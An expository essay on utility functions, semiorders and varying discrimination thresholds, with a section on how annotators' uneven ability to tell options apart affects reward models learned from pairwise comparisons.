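# Utility functions, varying discriminability and learning rewards from pairwise comparisons

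## Preferences, utility and the limits of discrimination

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that, of any two, a person prefers the one with the higher number. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe what people want. Engineers use them to train AI systems. They ask people which of two outputs is better, fit numbers to the answers, and train the system to produce outputs with high numbers. In both cases the numbers are based on human judgements, and people cannot always tell which of two options is better. How finely they discriminate varies with the person, the option and the pair of options, but many standard methods treat it as constant.

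### Preference relations and utility functions

A person's preference relation over a set of options is the set of her strict preferences, where x ≻ y means that she prefers x to y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, because they belong to somebody, and comparative, because a person can prefer x to y without thinking x good. She cannot prefer x to y and also y to x. If she prefers neither, she counts as indifferent, written x ~ y.

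Indifference therefore covers every case in which she prefers neither x nor y. She may be unable to tell them apart, she may tell them apart but find them equally good, or she may have no way of weighing them against each other, like someone who has to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

A utility function u represents her preference relation if u(x) > u(y) holds exactly when x ≻ y. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do any other three numbers in the same order, such as 100, 2 and 1. This kind of utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order matters, so it makes no sense to ask whether she prefers tea to coffee by more than she prefers coffee to water. Economists had earlier thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that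 nobody had an accurate way to measure such amounts, and that social scientists should use only the order.

With cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences also matter, as they do with temperature, where 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive cardinal utilities from choices between lotteries. The best option gets the value 1 and the worst gets 0. If our drinker is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, coffee gets 0.7. The gap between tea and coffee is then 0.3, less than half the gap between coffee and water. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but changing them does not affect how the gaps compare. A value gap, the difference in true utility between two options, therefore requires a cardinal scale.

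Both kinds of function represent indifference by equal numbers. If u(x) = u(y) and u(y) = u(z), then u(x) = u(z), so indifference has to be transitive. A person who is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but who prefers x to z, has no utility function in this sense, because u(x) would have to be both equal to u(z) and greater than it. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) restates a theorem by Georg Cantor that, when the set of options is finite or countably infinite, a utility function exists if and only if the relation "at least as good as" is complete and transitive. This amounts to requiring that strict preference and indifference both be transitive.

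Treating indifference as equal utility is a strong claim about people, because it implies that they have a strict preference whenever two options differ in utility, however slightly. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, concluded that the usual theory assumes that decision makers have "a virtually perfect discriminating power".

### Intransitive indifference

In the late 1930s, the economist W. E. Armstrong was among the first to deny that indifference is always transitive. The best-known example comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) starts from the premise that utility is not perfectly discriminable. Suzuki quotes Luce's example.

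Suppose a coffee drinker prefers one cube of sugar in her cup to five. She is offered 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400, with 1 + i/100 cubes of sugar in cup i, so cup 0 holds one cube and cup 400 holds five. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so she is indifferent between cups 0 and 1, between cups 1 and 2, and so on up to cups 399 and 400. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between cups 0 and 400. But she prefers cup 0, so her indifference is not transitive.

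One way to defend transitivity is to treat it as a standard of rationality that real drinkers fall short of because they can't taste small differences. On that view, the coffee drinker does prefer cup 0 to cup 1 but doesn't notice. The best-known argument for this standard is the money pump, which works only against cycles of strict preference. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each trade up. Starting with A, she pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back, and is 30 cents poorer. The coffee drinker has no such cycle, because all her strict preferences are for less sugar, and she would pay nothing to swap one cup for its neighbour.

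If she accepts any swap to which she is indifferent, somebody can lead her from cup 0 to cup 400 in steps she never minds. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a worse case in 1990, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000, each of which hurts negligibly more than the last. He gets $10,000 every time he advances the dial by one, but he can never turn it back. Each step looks worth taking, yet he may end up in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. So intransitive indifference can harm the person who has it. That harm doesn't show that people can feel the single steps, though, and transitive indifference seems very hard to defend as a description of actual preferences.

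The textbook model is still a usable idealisation where options lie far apart. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe this model as setting the smallest noticeable difference to zero. Luce instead let that difference be positive. He axiomatised semiorders, a class of preference relations in which a strict preference appears only once the difference in utility is large enough to notice.

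The coffee example conflates two abilities that can differ within one person. *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, a short note on psychological measurement, distinguishes the question of which cup is sweeter from the question of which cup somebody prefers. A person's liking for sugar should not affect her answer to the first question, but her answer to the second depends on what the psychologist Clyde Coombs called her ideal point, here the amount of sugar she likes best. Somebody whose ideal is two cubes may immediately taste the difference between one and a half and two and a half cubes and still not care which she gets, because the value gap between them is zero for her. For preferences, discriminability is how readily a person can tell which of two options is better, given the value gap between them.

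### Just-noticeable differences and Weber's law

The study of what people can tell apart is older than the economic debate. In 1834, Ernst Heinrich Weber asked how much a stimulus has to change before a person notices. Suppose a person is given two lumps of ore, one weighing S grams and the other a little more, and is asked which is heavier. If they weigh the same, she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. As the difference grows, her rate of correct answers climbs gradually towards 100%. Because there is no point at which she suddenly begins to perceive the difference, the experimenter has to pick a success rate, commonly 75%. The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest difference that a person detects at that rate. A stricter rate gives a larger JND for the same person and the same lumps.

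Weber's law is the empirical rule that the JND grows in proportion to the stimulus. If the JND for lifted weights is 2%, a person needs a difference of 2 grams to tell a 100-gram lump from a heavier one, and 10 grams if the lighter lump weighs 500. If 5 grams are added to each lump, she will notice the change in the 100-gram lump but not in the 500-gram one. On a logarithmic scale, the same threshold applies to both lumps, because she notices an increase when the natural logarithm of the weight rises by more than log 1.02, or about 0.02. Going from 100 to 105 grams raises it by about 0.05, and going from 500 to 505 raises it by about 0.01.

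Argenziano and Gilboa call Weber's law a rather good first approximation, but it has exceptions. For pure tones above 1,000 hertz, the just-noticeable difference is about 0.6% of the frequency, as the law predicts, but below 500 hertz it stays near 3 hertz.

Applied to the coffee, the law implies that a fixed threshold is a problem, because a difference in sugar that the drinker notices at one end of the row is imperceptible at the other. If the JND for sugar were 10%, she could tell cup 0, which holds one cube, from cup 10, which holds a tenth of a cube more. Starting from cup 350, which holds four and a half cubes, she would have to go 45 cups further before she noticed a difference.

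JNDs also bear on the debate over whether utility is ordinal or cardinal. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that the first dollar of daily spending makes a very noticeable difference to someone who is starving, while someone who already spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice one more. There are probably more JNDs between $0 and $100 than between $100 and $200. They propose measuring how strongly a person prefers one option to another by counting the JNDs between them, so the preference for x over y is stronger than the preference for y over z if more JNDs separate x from y than y from z. Francis Edgeworth went further in 1881, holding that just-perceivable increments of pleasure are equal for all people.

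Counting JNDs measures value only if every JND is worth the same. In the money case, each further dollar may be worth less to the person while she notices equal differences in value equally well, or every dollar may be worth the same to her while she discriminates less finely between large sums. Both explanations fit the same record of which differences she noticed and which she missed. Choosing between them requires an assumption about her discrimination or other evidence, such as her choices between lotteries.

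### Judging options in pairs

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two options is better. The main alternative is a rating, where a person gives each option a number or category on its own, say from 1 to 5. The main argument for pairs is that they are easier to judge. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, a 2020 paper on scoring conversations with chatbots, argues that a judge who gives numbers must keep the same standard from one item to the next, whereas a judge who chooses the better of two only has to consider those two. In that paper, two experts compared conversations in pairs, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer, and reached an agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both were trained researchers working under guidance, so the figure does not show how well ordinary judges would agree.

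*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tests this more directly by having annotators judge aesthetic quality through both ratings and pairwise comparisons. The annotators used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of items they gave a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%, so a 4 from one annotator does not mean the same as a 4 from another. Pairwise comparisons had a smaller advantage in the rankings. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's was between 0.78 and 0.92 with pairs, and between 0.71 and 0.87 with ratings. Annotators still differed when comparing pairs, as some never declared a tie while others did so in up to a quarter of cases.

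Pairwise comparisons also have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows quickly: 4 options make 6 pairs, 10 make 45 and 100 make 4,950. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, warns that a person can rank two bad options without any sign that both are bad. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) recommends dividing the work between ratings and comparisons, because ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are far better for ordering the top options. However, the top options tend to be close in value, and people discriminate worst between close pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says that comparisons used as training data are often easier and more reliable than scores, but become noisy and expensive when the two items are too similar.

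A single comparison also records only which option a person prefers. Someone who slightly prefers x and someone who strongly prefers it both answer "x". The size of the value gap has to be inferred from something else, usually how consistent the choices are. If people pick x over y nearly every time, the gap is taken to be large, and if they split almost evenly, it is taken to be small.

Developers of AI systems rely on this inference when they train a reward model, a learned estimate of the utility function the system is to maximise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) outlines the standard approach. A language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one. Developers fit the reward model to many such choices so that the picked answers tend to get higher scores. They usually use the Bradley–Terry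 model, in which the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces new answers and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher, so errors in the scores affect what the system learns to do.

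Suppose two pairs of answers have exactly the same value gap. The answers in one pair are short and plain, and annotators pick the better one 90% of the time. The answers in the other are long and technical, and annotators pick the better one only 60% of the time. A method with one fixed noise level will assign the first pair a much larger gap, because under that assumption only a larger gap can explain the higher rate. More generally, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when the attention people pay differs from pair to pair, in general no single set of scores reproduces their choices under the Bradley–Terry model, although practitioners still fit one.

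## Representing preferences with one fixed threshold

The simplest way to allow for imperfect discrimination is to keep the utility function and add a threshold δ, a positive number that is the same for all options. In this constant-threshold representation, a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ. She is indifferent if the two utilities differ by at most δ.

Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference in sugar only when it exceeds a tenth of a cube. Let cup i have utility −i/100, so that more sugar means lower utility, and let δ be 0.1. Then she is indifferent between cup 0 and every cup up to cup 10, but prefers cup 0 to cup 11 and every later cup. Her indifference is intransitive, as it should be, because she is indifferent between cups 0 and 10 and between cups 10 and 20, but prefers cup 0 to cup 20, whose utility is 0.2 lower.

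The size of δ is a convention, because doubling δ along with all the utilities changes none of the preferences. Mathematicians usually set it to 1, as Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) do in *Unit representation of semiorders I*. With a strict inequality, u(x) > u(y) + δ, the threshold is the largest difference that the person fails to notice, while with a nonstrict one, u(x) ≥ u(y) + δ, it is the smallest difference she notices. Eppstein (2015) uses the nonstrict version in *The Parametric Closure Problem*. The two versions give different preferences only for pairs whose utilities differ by exactly δ, and on a finite set one can always choose the utilities so that no such pair exists.

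### Two patterns that rule out a fixed threshold

Some preference relations have no constant-threshold representation. Luce gave axioms for semiorders, and Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, reduced them to three. A relation is a semiorder if the following hold for all options x, y, z and w:

1. x ≻ x is never true (irreflexivity).
2. If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y.
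3. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

The list omits transitivity of strict preference because it follows from the listed axioms. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, axiom 2 requires that x ≻ z or y ≻ y. Axiom 1 excludes y ≻ y, so x ≻ z.

Axiom 2 rules out the 2+2 pattern, two pairs with a preference inside each pair and none between them. Suppose a person prefers fresh coffee to stale coffee and fresh tea to stale tea, but has no preference between either coffee and either tea. No utilities with a fixed threshold δ fit her preferences. Each fresh drink would have to be more than δ above its stale counterpart, so both fresh drinks would be more than δ above whichever stale drink had the lower utility. She would have to prefer the fresh drink of the other kind to that stale drink, but she has no preference between them.

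Axiom 3 rules out the pattern 3+1, in which a person prefers the first of three options to the second and the second to the third, but is indifferent between a fourth option and each of those three. For example, a traveller prefers a week in Rome for €500 to the same week for €700, and €700 to €900, but has no preference between any of these and a week in Athens. The utilities of the cheapest and most expensive weeks in Rome must differ by more than 2δ, but the utility of Athens can be within δ of both only if they differ by at most 2δ.

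Both examples involve unlike goods, and people may well have preferences of this kind. A fixed threshold is a plausible model of someone who misses small differences in sugar or weight, but a much worse model of someone who has trouble comparing Rome with Athens, because they would still have trouble if the price of Rome changed by a few hundred euros.

Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017), in *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths*, use a picture that makes the patterns easier to see. Draw each option as an interval of length δ that starts at its utility. The person prefers x to y when the interval for x lies completely to the right of the interval for y, and she is indifferent when the two intervals touch or overlap. In a 3+1, the three Rome intervals lie side by side without touching, and the Athens interval has to reach from the first to the last. It would have to be longer than the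 one in the middle, but all the intervals have the same length. (If lengths may differ, 3+1 becomes possible and only 2+2 remains excluded.)

### From comparisons to utilities

Scott and Suppes proved that a preference relation on finitely many options has a constant-threshold representation if and only if it is a semiorder. The arguments about tea and Athens show that a relation with such a representation must satisfy the semiorder axioms. The converse, that suitable utilities exist whenever the axioms hold, is harder to prove.

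One way to find the utilities, which Boyadzhiyska and colleagues use, is to set the threshold to 1 and turn every comparison into an inequality. If the person prefers x to y, the inequality is u(x) − u(y) ≥ 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number that keeps the gap strictly above the threshold. If she does not prefer x to y, it is u(x) − u(y) ≤ 1. For n options, they take ε below 1/n², which is small enough that the ε's in any cycle of inequalities add up to less than 1.

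Take four options a, b, c and d, and a person who prefers c to a, d to a and d to b, and is indifferent within the other three pairs. With ε = 0.05, her preferences require that

- u(c) − u(a), u(d) − u(a) and u(d) − u(b) are each at least 1.05;
- a and b, b and c, and c and d are each at most 1 apart.

One way to solve the system is to start with all four utilities at 0 and, wherever an inequality fails, lower the option whose utility is too high by as little as possible. Both a and b drop to −1.05, because a has to be at least 1.05 below c and b has to be at least 1.05 below d. Now c is 1.05 above b, which is too far, so c drops to −0.05. That leaves a only 1.00 below c, so a drops again, to −1.10. All the inequalities now hold. Adding 1.10 to each utility gives 0, 0.05, 1.05 and 1.10 for a, b, c and d.

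This procedure is a version of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths through a network. It fails only if some of the inequalities form a contradictory cycle. For the traveller, the two preferences among the Rome weeks require the €500 week's utility to be at least 2 + 2ε above the €900 week's, but her indifference between Athens and each of those weeks requires the two utilities to differ by at most 2. In the coffee and tea case, the two preferences likewise require the fresh drinks' total utility to exceed the stale drinks' total by at least 2 + 2ε, but two of the indifferences require it to exceed that total by at most 2.

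Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017), in *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths*, show that if strict preference is transitive, every contradiction involves one of these two patterns. They take a contradictory cycle with as few steps as possible. Suppose it contains a ≻ b, b ~ c and c ≻ d. If the person is indifferent between a and d, the four options form a 2+2. If she prefers a to d, that preference can replace all three steps, so the cycle was not the shortest. (She cannot prefer d to a, because transitivity would then make her prefer c to b.) If the cycle contains no such sequence, it must contain an indifference followed by two preferences, x ~ a, a ≻ b and b ≻ c. The same check on x and c yields either a shortcut or a 3+1. An algorithm can therefore return either a set of utilities or four options that prove there is none, in time polynomial in the number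 of options.

The original proof by Scott and Suppes first ranks all the options, including those between which the person is indifferent. In the example, she has no preference between a and b, but she prefers c to a and does not prefer c to b, so b ranks above a. The proof then gives the lowest option the value 0 and places the others one at a time, in ascending order. Among the options already placed, each new option goes more than 1 above the best one to which she prefers it, and less than 1 above the worst one to which she does not prefer it. Their formula gives 0, 1/2, 4/3 and 17/8 for the four options, which differ from the utilities found above but represent the same preferences.

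### Infinite sets of options

Scott and Suppes thought that no natural scientific situation strictly requires infinite data, since even an instrument with a continuous scale is calibrated using a finite number of qualitative judgements. But economic models often treat money and time as continuous, and the theorem does not carry over to infinite sets.

Suppose someone with perfect discrimination is choosing between €1 and the sums €2, €1.50, €1.33 and so on, where the nth sum is 1 + 1/n euros. She always prefers more money, so the amount itself is an ordinary utility function for her, and her preferences satisfy all three axioms. But they have no constant-threshold representation. Each step down the list would have to lower her utility by more than δ, so n steps would lower it by more than nδ. She prefers every sum on the list to €1, so the utility gap between €2 and €1 would have to exceed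 nδ for every n, and no real number is that large.

The trouble comes from infinite chains of strict preferences that are bounded, meaning that one option is above the whole chain and another is below it. Kenneth Manders in 1981 and Avraham Beja and Itzhak Gilboa in 1992 proved that a semiorder on a countable set, one whose elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, has a constant-threshold representation exactly when every bounded chain of strict preferences is finite. Bouyssou and Pirlot, who give a more elementary proof, note that many other preference structures, such as interval orders and the relations that ordinary utility functions represent, need no extra condition when the set is countably infinite rather than finite. *Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* (2017) instead keeps all semiorders and takes the utilities from a richer system than the real numbers, one whose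 elements can still be added and ordered.

Uncountable sets, such as all amounts of sugar between one cube and five, need a further condition. Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, restates the full result, where this condition is called s-separability. It requires a countable set of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, the set contains one option that is worse than x and ranks at least as high as y, and one that is better than y and ranks no higher than x. Some condition of this sort is unavoidable because a utility function can have only countably many separate jumps. Each jump skips an interval of values that contains a fraction, and there are only countably many fractions.

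On finite and countable sets, a semiorder has a strict representation exactly when it has a nonstrict one, but Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders II*, show that this fails on uncountable sets. Suppose the options are all the real numbers, and a person prefers x to y exactly when x exceeds y by more than 1. The numbers themselves are a strict representation with threshold 1. In a nonstrict representation v, the value of s + 1 would have to be below v(s) + 1, because she does not prefer s + 1 to s. Every number above s + 1 would need a value of at least v(s) + 1, because she does prefer it to s. So v would have to jump at s + 1 for every real number s, but an increasing function can have only countably many jumps. The distinction matters little in practice, because no experiment can isolate a difference of exactly δ.

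### The threshold as the unit of the scale

The four options above have infinitely many representations with threshold 1. Two more are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.95:

| Pair | Preference | Gap with 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 | Gap with 0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | none | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| b, c | none | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| c, d | none | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| a, c | c ≻ a | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| b, d | d ≻ b | 1.2 | 1.05 |
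| a, d | d ≻ a | 1.8 | 1.95 |

The preferences are identical in both columns because the same three pairs have gaps above 1. But the gap between a and b is as large as the gap between b and c in one column, four and a half times as large in the other, and a twentieth as large in the solution found from the inequalities. The preferences require only that each gap between neighbours be positive and at most 1, and that any two adjacent gaps add up to more than 1, so d can be anywhere from just over one threshold to three thresholds above a.

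Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006) point out in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* that the scale would be only ordinal without a threshold. The threshold makes the numbers more informative, so many transformations that keep their order no longer fit the preferences. For example, squaring 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 gives 0, 0.36, 1.44 and 3.24. The order is the same, but b and c are now 1.08 apart, which is more than the threshold, so the person would have to prefer c to b.

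The preferences determine large differences in utility more precisely, in proportion to their size, than small ones. The coffee drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 11, cup 11 to cup 22, and so on to cup 396. These are 36 strict preferences in a row, so cup 0 must be more than 36 thresholds above cup 400. She is also indifferent between cups 0 and 10, between cups 10 and 20, and so on to cup 400. These are 40 indifferences, so the distance is at most 40 thresholds. Her preferences therefore fix the length of the whole row to within about a tenth, though they barely constrain how the utility is divided among the eleven cups from 0 to 10. In this sense the threshold is the unit of the scale, like a stick with no markings used to measure a room.

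Adding more options does not necessarily determine how a person's utility varies within a threshold. Suppose she can choose among all amounts s of something she wants more of, measured in thresholds, so that she prefers one amount to another when it is larger by more than 1. The utility function u(s) = s represents her preferences, and so does u(s) = s + 0.1 sin(2πs), which rises slowly in some places and quickly in others. Both functions are increasing and grow by exactly 1 whenever s grows by 1, so they represent the same preferences for every pair of amounts. Bouyssou and Pirlot's construction for countable sets allows the same freedom. They pick one group of options among which the person is indifferent, assign numbers to that group in the right order, and derive the other utilities from those numbers.

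Only indifference sets upper limits on distance, so there is no upper limit between two options that no chain of indifferences connects. Suppose a cup of seawater is added as a fifth option, and the person prefers each of a, b, c and d to it. The seawater could be two thresholds below a or two thousand. Estevan joins such separate parts by shifting one of them until they are two thresholds apart, but any distance above one threshold would work. A procedure that always forces a choice, and so never records indifference, gives no upper limits under this model.

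Preferences can have a constant-threshold representation even if each threshold is not worth the same to the person. In Luce's own theory, the just-noticeable difference could vary with the level of utility. Scott and Suppes showed that, for finitely many options, the utilities of any semiorder can be chosen so that the threshold is constant, just as taking logarithms turns a threshold of 2% of a weight into a fixed one. The new utilities fit the same preferences but have different gaps between them. If the drinker discriminates half as finely among very sweet cups as among mildly sweet ones, a constant-threshold representation will place the very sweet cups about half as far apart for the same difference in value.

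## When the threshold is not the same everywhere

A person's threshold can depend on the level of utility, as when she notices small differences between small sums of money but not between large ones. It can depend on the option, as when one job is hard to compare with any other. It can also depend on the pair, as when she easily ranks two jobs of the same kind but not two of different kinds. If the threshold varies only with the level, we can usually stretch or compress parts of the utility scale to make the threshold constant. If it varies with the option or the pair, there may be no scale on which it is constant.

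### A threshold that changes along the scale

Suppose the threshold at utility u is δ(u), so that a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ(u(y)). For example, if the options are sums of money, utility equals the amount, and the threshold is 10% of that amount, she prefers a sum to €100 only if it exceeds €110, and to €1,000 only if it exceeds €1,100. Luce showed that semiorders are substantially equivalent to utility functions with variable thresholds of this kind.

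To make the threshold constant, one looks for a new scale v, increasing in u, that satisfies

v(u + δ(u)) = v(u) + 1

at every level u. On the old scale, she prefers x to y when u(x) is above the level u(y) + δ(u(y)). Since v is increasing, this happens exactly when the new value of x is above the new value of that level, which by the equation is the new value of y plus 1. So v represents the same preferences with a threshold of 1.

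We can build v in steps. If €100 has the value 0, then €110 must have the value 1, €121 the value 2 and €133.10 the value 3. Between €100 and €110, we can choose any values that increase from 0 to 1, such as 0.5 for €105. The equation then gives 1.5 for €115.50 and 2.5 for €127.05, and applying it downwards gives the values below €100. The same construction works for any continuous, positive threshold, provided that u + δ(u) rises with u. The steps cannot converge to a finite level, because they would have to shrink to zero there, but the threshold at that level is positive.

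Under Weber's law the threshold is a fixed fraction c of the level u, so the equation becomes v((1 + c)u) = v(u) + 1. One solution is v(u) = log u / log(1 + c), because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. As with any constant threshold, adding a function that repeats once per threshold changes none of the preferences, so v + h(v) is also a solution for any h with period 1, as long as the sum still increases.

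Data on other success rates can rule out the wave. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) describes a family of semiorders, one for each rate at which a person picks the better option, with thresholds that plausibly shrink to zero as the rate falls to 50%. If Weber's law holds at every rate, with a threshold of 10% at one rate and 1% at a lower one, for example, the logarithm makes all the thresholds constant. A wave that repeats every 10% keeps the 10% threshold constant but makes the 1% threshold larger in some places than in others. Only the logarithm keeps every threshold constant, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

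The method works even when the threshold does not follow Weber's law. For pure tones, the threshold is about 3 hertz below 500 hertz and about 0.6% of the frequency above 1,000 hertz, so the new scale is linear in the lower range and logarithmic in the upper one. It has 100 just-noticeable differences between 200 and 500 hertz, and about 116 between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz.

Integrating 1/δ(u) along the scale generally gives only an approximate JND scale, because it treats each threshold as infinitely small. For Weber's law the integral is still a logarithm, but its unit is slightly different. With a 10% threshold, it gives 6.9 JNDs between €100 and €200 instead of the correct 7.3. For other thresholds it can have the wrong shape. If δ(u) = 2√u + 1, the exact solution is v(u) = √u, because u + 2√u + 1 is the square of √u + 1. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 100 to 121 are then both one JND long,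 but the integral makes the first less than half as long as the second. Gustav Fechner published his theory of how to measure sensation in 1860, and since the 1870s critics, later including Luce, have accused him of faulty mathematics in his use of JNDs. Dzhafarov and Colonius think these critics misread him, though they blame much of the misunderstanding on his exposition.

The condition that u + δ(u) rises with u matters more than the shape of δ. Suppose the threshold is 5 at level 10 but 1 at level 12. The person would prefer an option at level 14 to one at level 12, but not to one at level 10, even though the option at level 10 is worse than the one at level 12. If we draw each option as an interval from u to u + δ(u), the interval from 12 to 13 lies inside the interval from 10 to 15. Stretching or compressing the scale can't give these intervals the same length, because one will still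 lie inside the other.

Aleskerov and colleagues think that requiring no interval to lie strictly inside another generalises the finite theory to infinite sets better than a constant threshold does. An example they take from Peter Fishburn has one option for each whole number and one more above them all. If the numbers are years of healthy life, somebody might prefer one lifespan to another when it is longer by more than a year, and prefer an endless life to any finite one. Her preferences form a semiorder, but no constant threshold fits them, because utility would have to rise by more than the threshold with every two extra years and still stay below the utility of the endless life. Shrinking thresholds do fit if n years have utility n/(n + 1), the endless life has utility 1, and the threshold at n years is the utility gained from one more year. None of the resulting intervals lies strictly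 inside another.

### A threshold for each option

A nurse has offers from three hospitals for the same work, at €50,000, €45,000 and €40,000 a year, and a fourth offer to run a small clinic abroad. She prefers the better-paid of any two hospital offers, but has no preference between the clinic and any of the hospitals. No fixed threshold fits this pattern, which is called a 3+1. A threshold that varies along the scale can fit it only if it produces nested intervals, with one interval inside another. Without nesting, the scale could be transformed to make the threshold fixed.

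An interval order gives each option y its own threshold δ(y), and the nurse prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ(y). Each option y then has an interval from u(y) to u(y) + δ(y), and she prefers x to y when x's interval lies entirely above y's. Fishburn proved in 1970 that a preference relation on a finite or countable set has such a representation exactly when it satisfies the first two semiorder axioms, which exclude the 2+2 pattern but allow 3+1.

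For a finite set of offers, one can find the intervals by counting. An offer's utility is the number of offers the nurse prefers it to. The top of its interval is the highest utility among the offers she does not prefer to it, including the offer itself.

| Offer | Preferred to | Utility (bottom of interval) | Top of interval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, €50,000 | two offers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
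| Hospital, €45,000 | one offer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital, €40,000 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinic | none | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best hospital offer has utility 2, which is above the tops of the other two hospital offers' intervals but not above the top of the clinic's, so the intervals reproduce her preferences.

Counting works for every finite interval order. Suppose she prefers x to y but does not prefer z to y. If she prefers z to some option w, she must also prefer x to w, because axiom 2 forbids x ≻ y and z ≻ w without x ≻ w or z ≻ y. She therefore prefers x to everything to which she prefers z, and also to y, so x has a higher count than z. The top of y's interval is the highest utility among the options she does not prefer to y, so the utility of x is above it. If she does not prefer x to y, then x is one of those options, and its utility cannot be above the top.

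A wide interval can naturally be read as a range of values that the clinic might have for the nurse, so that she chooses a hospital over the clinic only if the hospital's lowest value exceeds the clinic's highest. Calling the bottom of the interval the clinic's utility is then a convention, and the top or the middle would serve as well. Her preferences don't determine whether the clinic is worth as little to her as the worst hospital offer or as much as the best. They also don't limit how wide the clinic's interval is, since it could run from −100 to 100 without changing any of the comparisons.

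### A threshold for each pair

Suppose a second clinic offers the nurse the same work as the first for less money. She prefers the first clinic to the second, but still has no preference between either clinic and any hospital. Two of the hospital offers and the two clinics form a 2+2, which even an interval order cannot represent. The utility of the better hospital offer can be at most the top of the worse clinic's interval, which is below the utility of the better clinic. The utility of the better clinic can be at most the top of the worse hospital offer's interval, which is below the utility of the better hospital offer. The utility of the better hospital offer would therefore have to be less than itself.

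She easily ranks clinics against each other but finds it hard to compare a clinic with a hospital, so the threshold has to depend on the pair. In the most general version, which Aleskerov and colleagues survey, she prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) exceeds a nonnegative threshold ε(x, y), with ε(x, y) = ε(y, x).

On a finite or countable set, this model can represent any preferences without cycles. The utilities can be any numbers that are higher for x than for y whenever she prefers x to y. The threshold for a pair can be 0 if she prefers one option, and must be at least the difference between the two utilities if she has no preference. The nurse's hospital offers could have utilities 1 and 0 and the clinics 1,001 and 1,000, provided the thresholds between hospitals and clinics were at least 1,001. All four utilities could also lie between 0 and 1.

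The model even allows her to prefer x to y and y to z but not x to z. One way to exclude this is to require that ε(x, z) is at most ε(x, y) + ε(y, z), as with distances on a map. Then if she prefers x to y and y to z, the utility gap between x and z exceeds ε(x, y) + ε(y, z), and therefore ε(x, z). On finite sets, this version represents exactly the transitive strict preferences, but we can still infer little from it about how far apart the options are.

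A theory of pair-dependent thresholds therefore needs some restriction on how they vary. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, proposes one for choices between lotteries. In his motivating example, a person readily prefers a sure prize to one that is one unit smaller, say €1,001 to €1,000, but may be indifferent between either sum and an even chance of €950 or €1,100. Her threshold is much smaller when one option is better in every respect than when each has an advantage over the other.

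In Koida's model, she prefers lottery p to lottery q when the expected utility of p exceeds that of q by more than a threshold δ(p, q). This threshold depends only on the direction of the change from q to p, meaning which prizes become more likely, which become less likely, and in what proportions. Moving from a 40% to a 50% chance of the hospital job, with the clinic as the alternative, is in the same direction as moving from 0% to 100%, so both changes have the same threshold. Replacing €1,000 with €1,001 is in a different direction and can have a threshold of zero.

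The usual theory of expected utility does not allow such thresholds. Its independence axiom requires that if she prefers p to q, she also prefers a 1% chance of p to a 1% chance of q when the remaining 99% goes to the same third lottery. This mixing makes the gap in expected utility a hundred times smaller, which can easily put it below a positive threshold. Koida cites Fishburn's 1968 result that a semiorder on lotteries that satisfies independence must have transitive indifference. Koida's own axiom is weaker and allows mixing in a third lottery to turn a preference into indifference, but not to reverse a preference or turn indifference into a preference.

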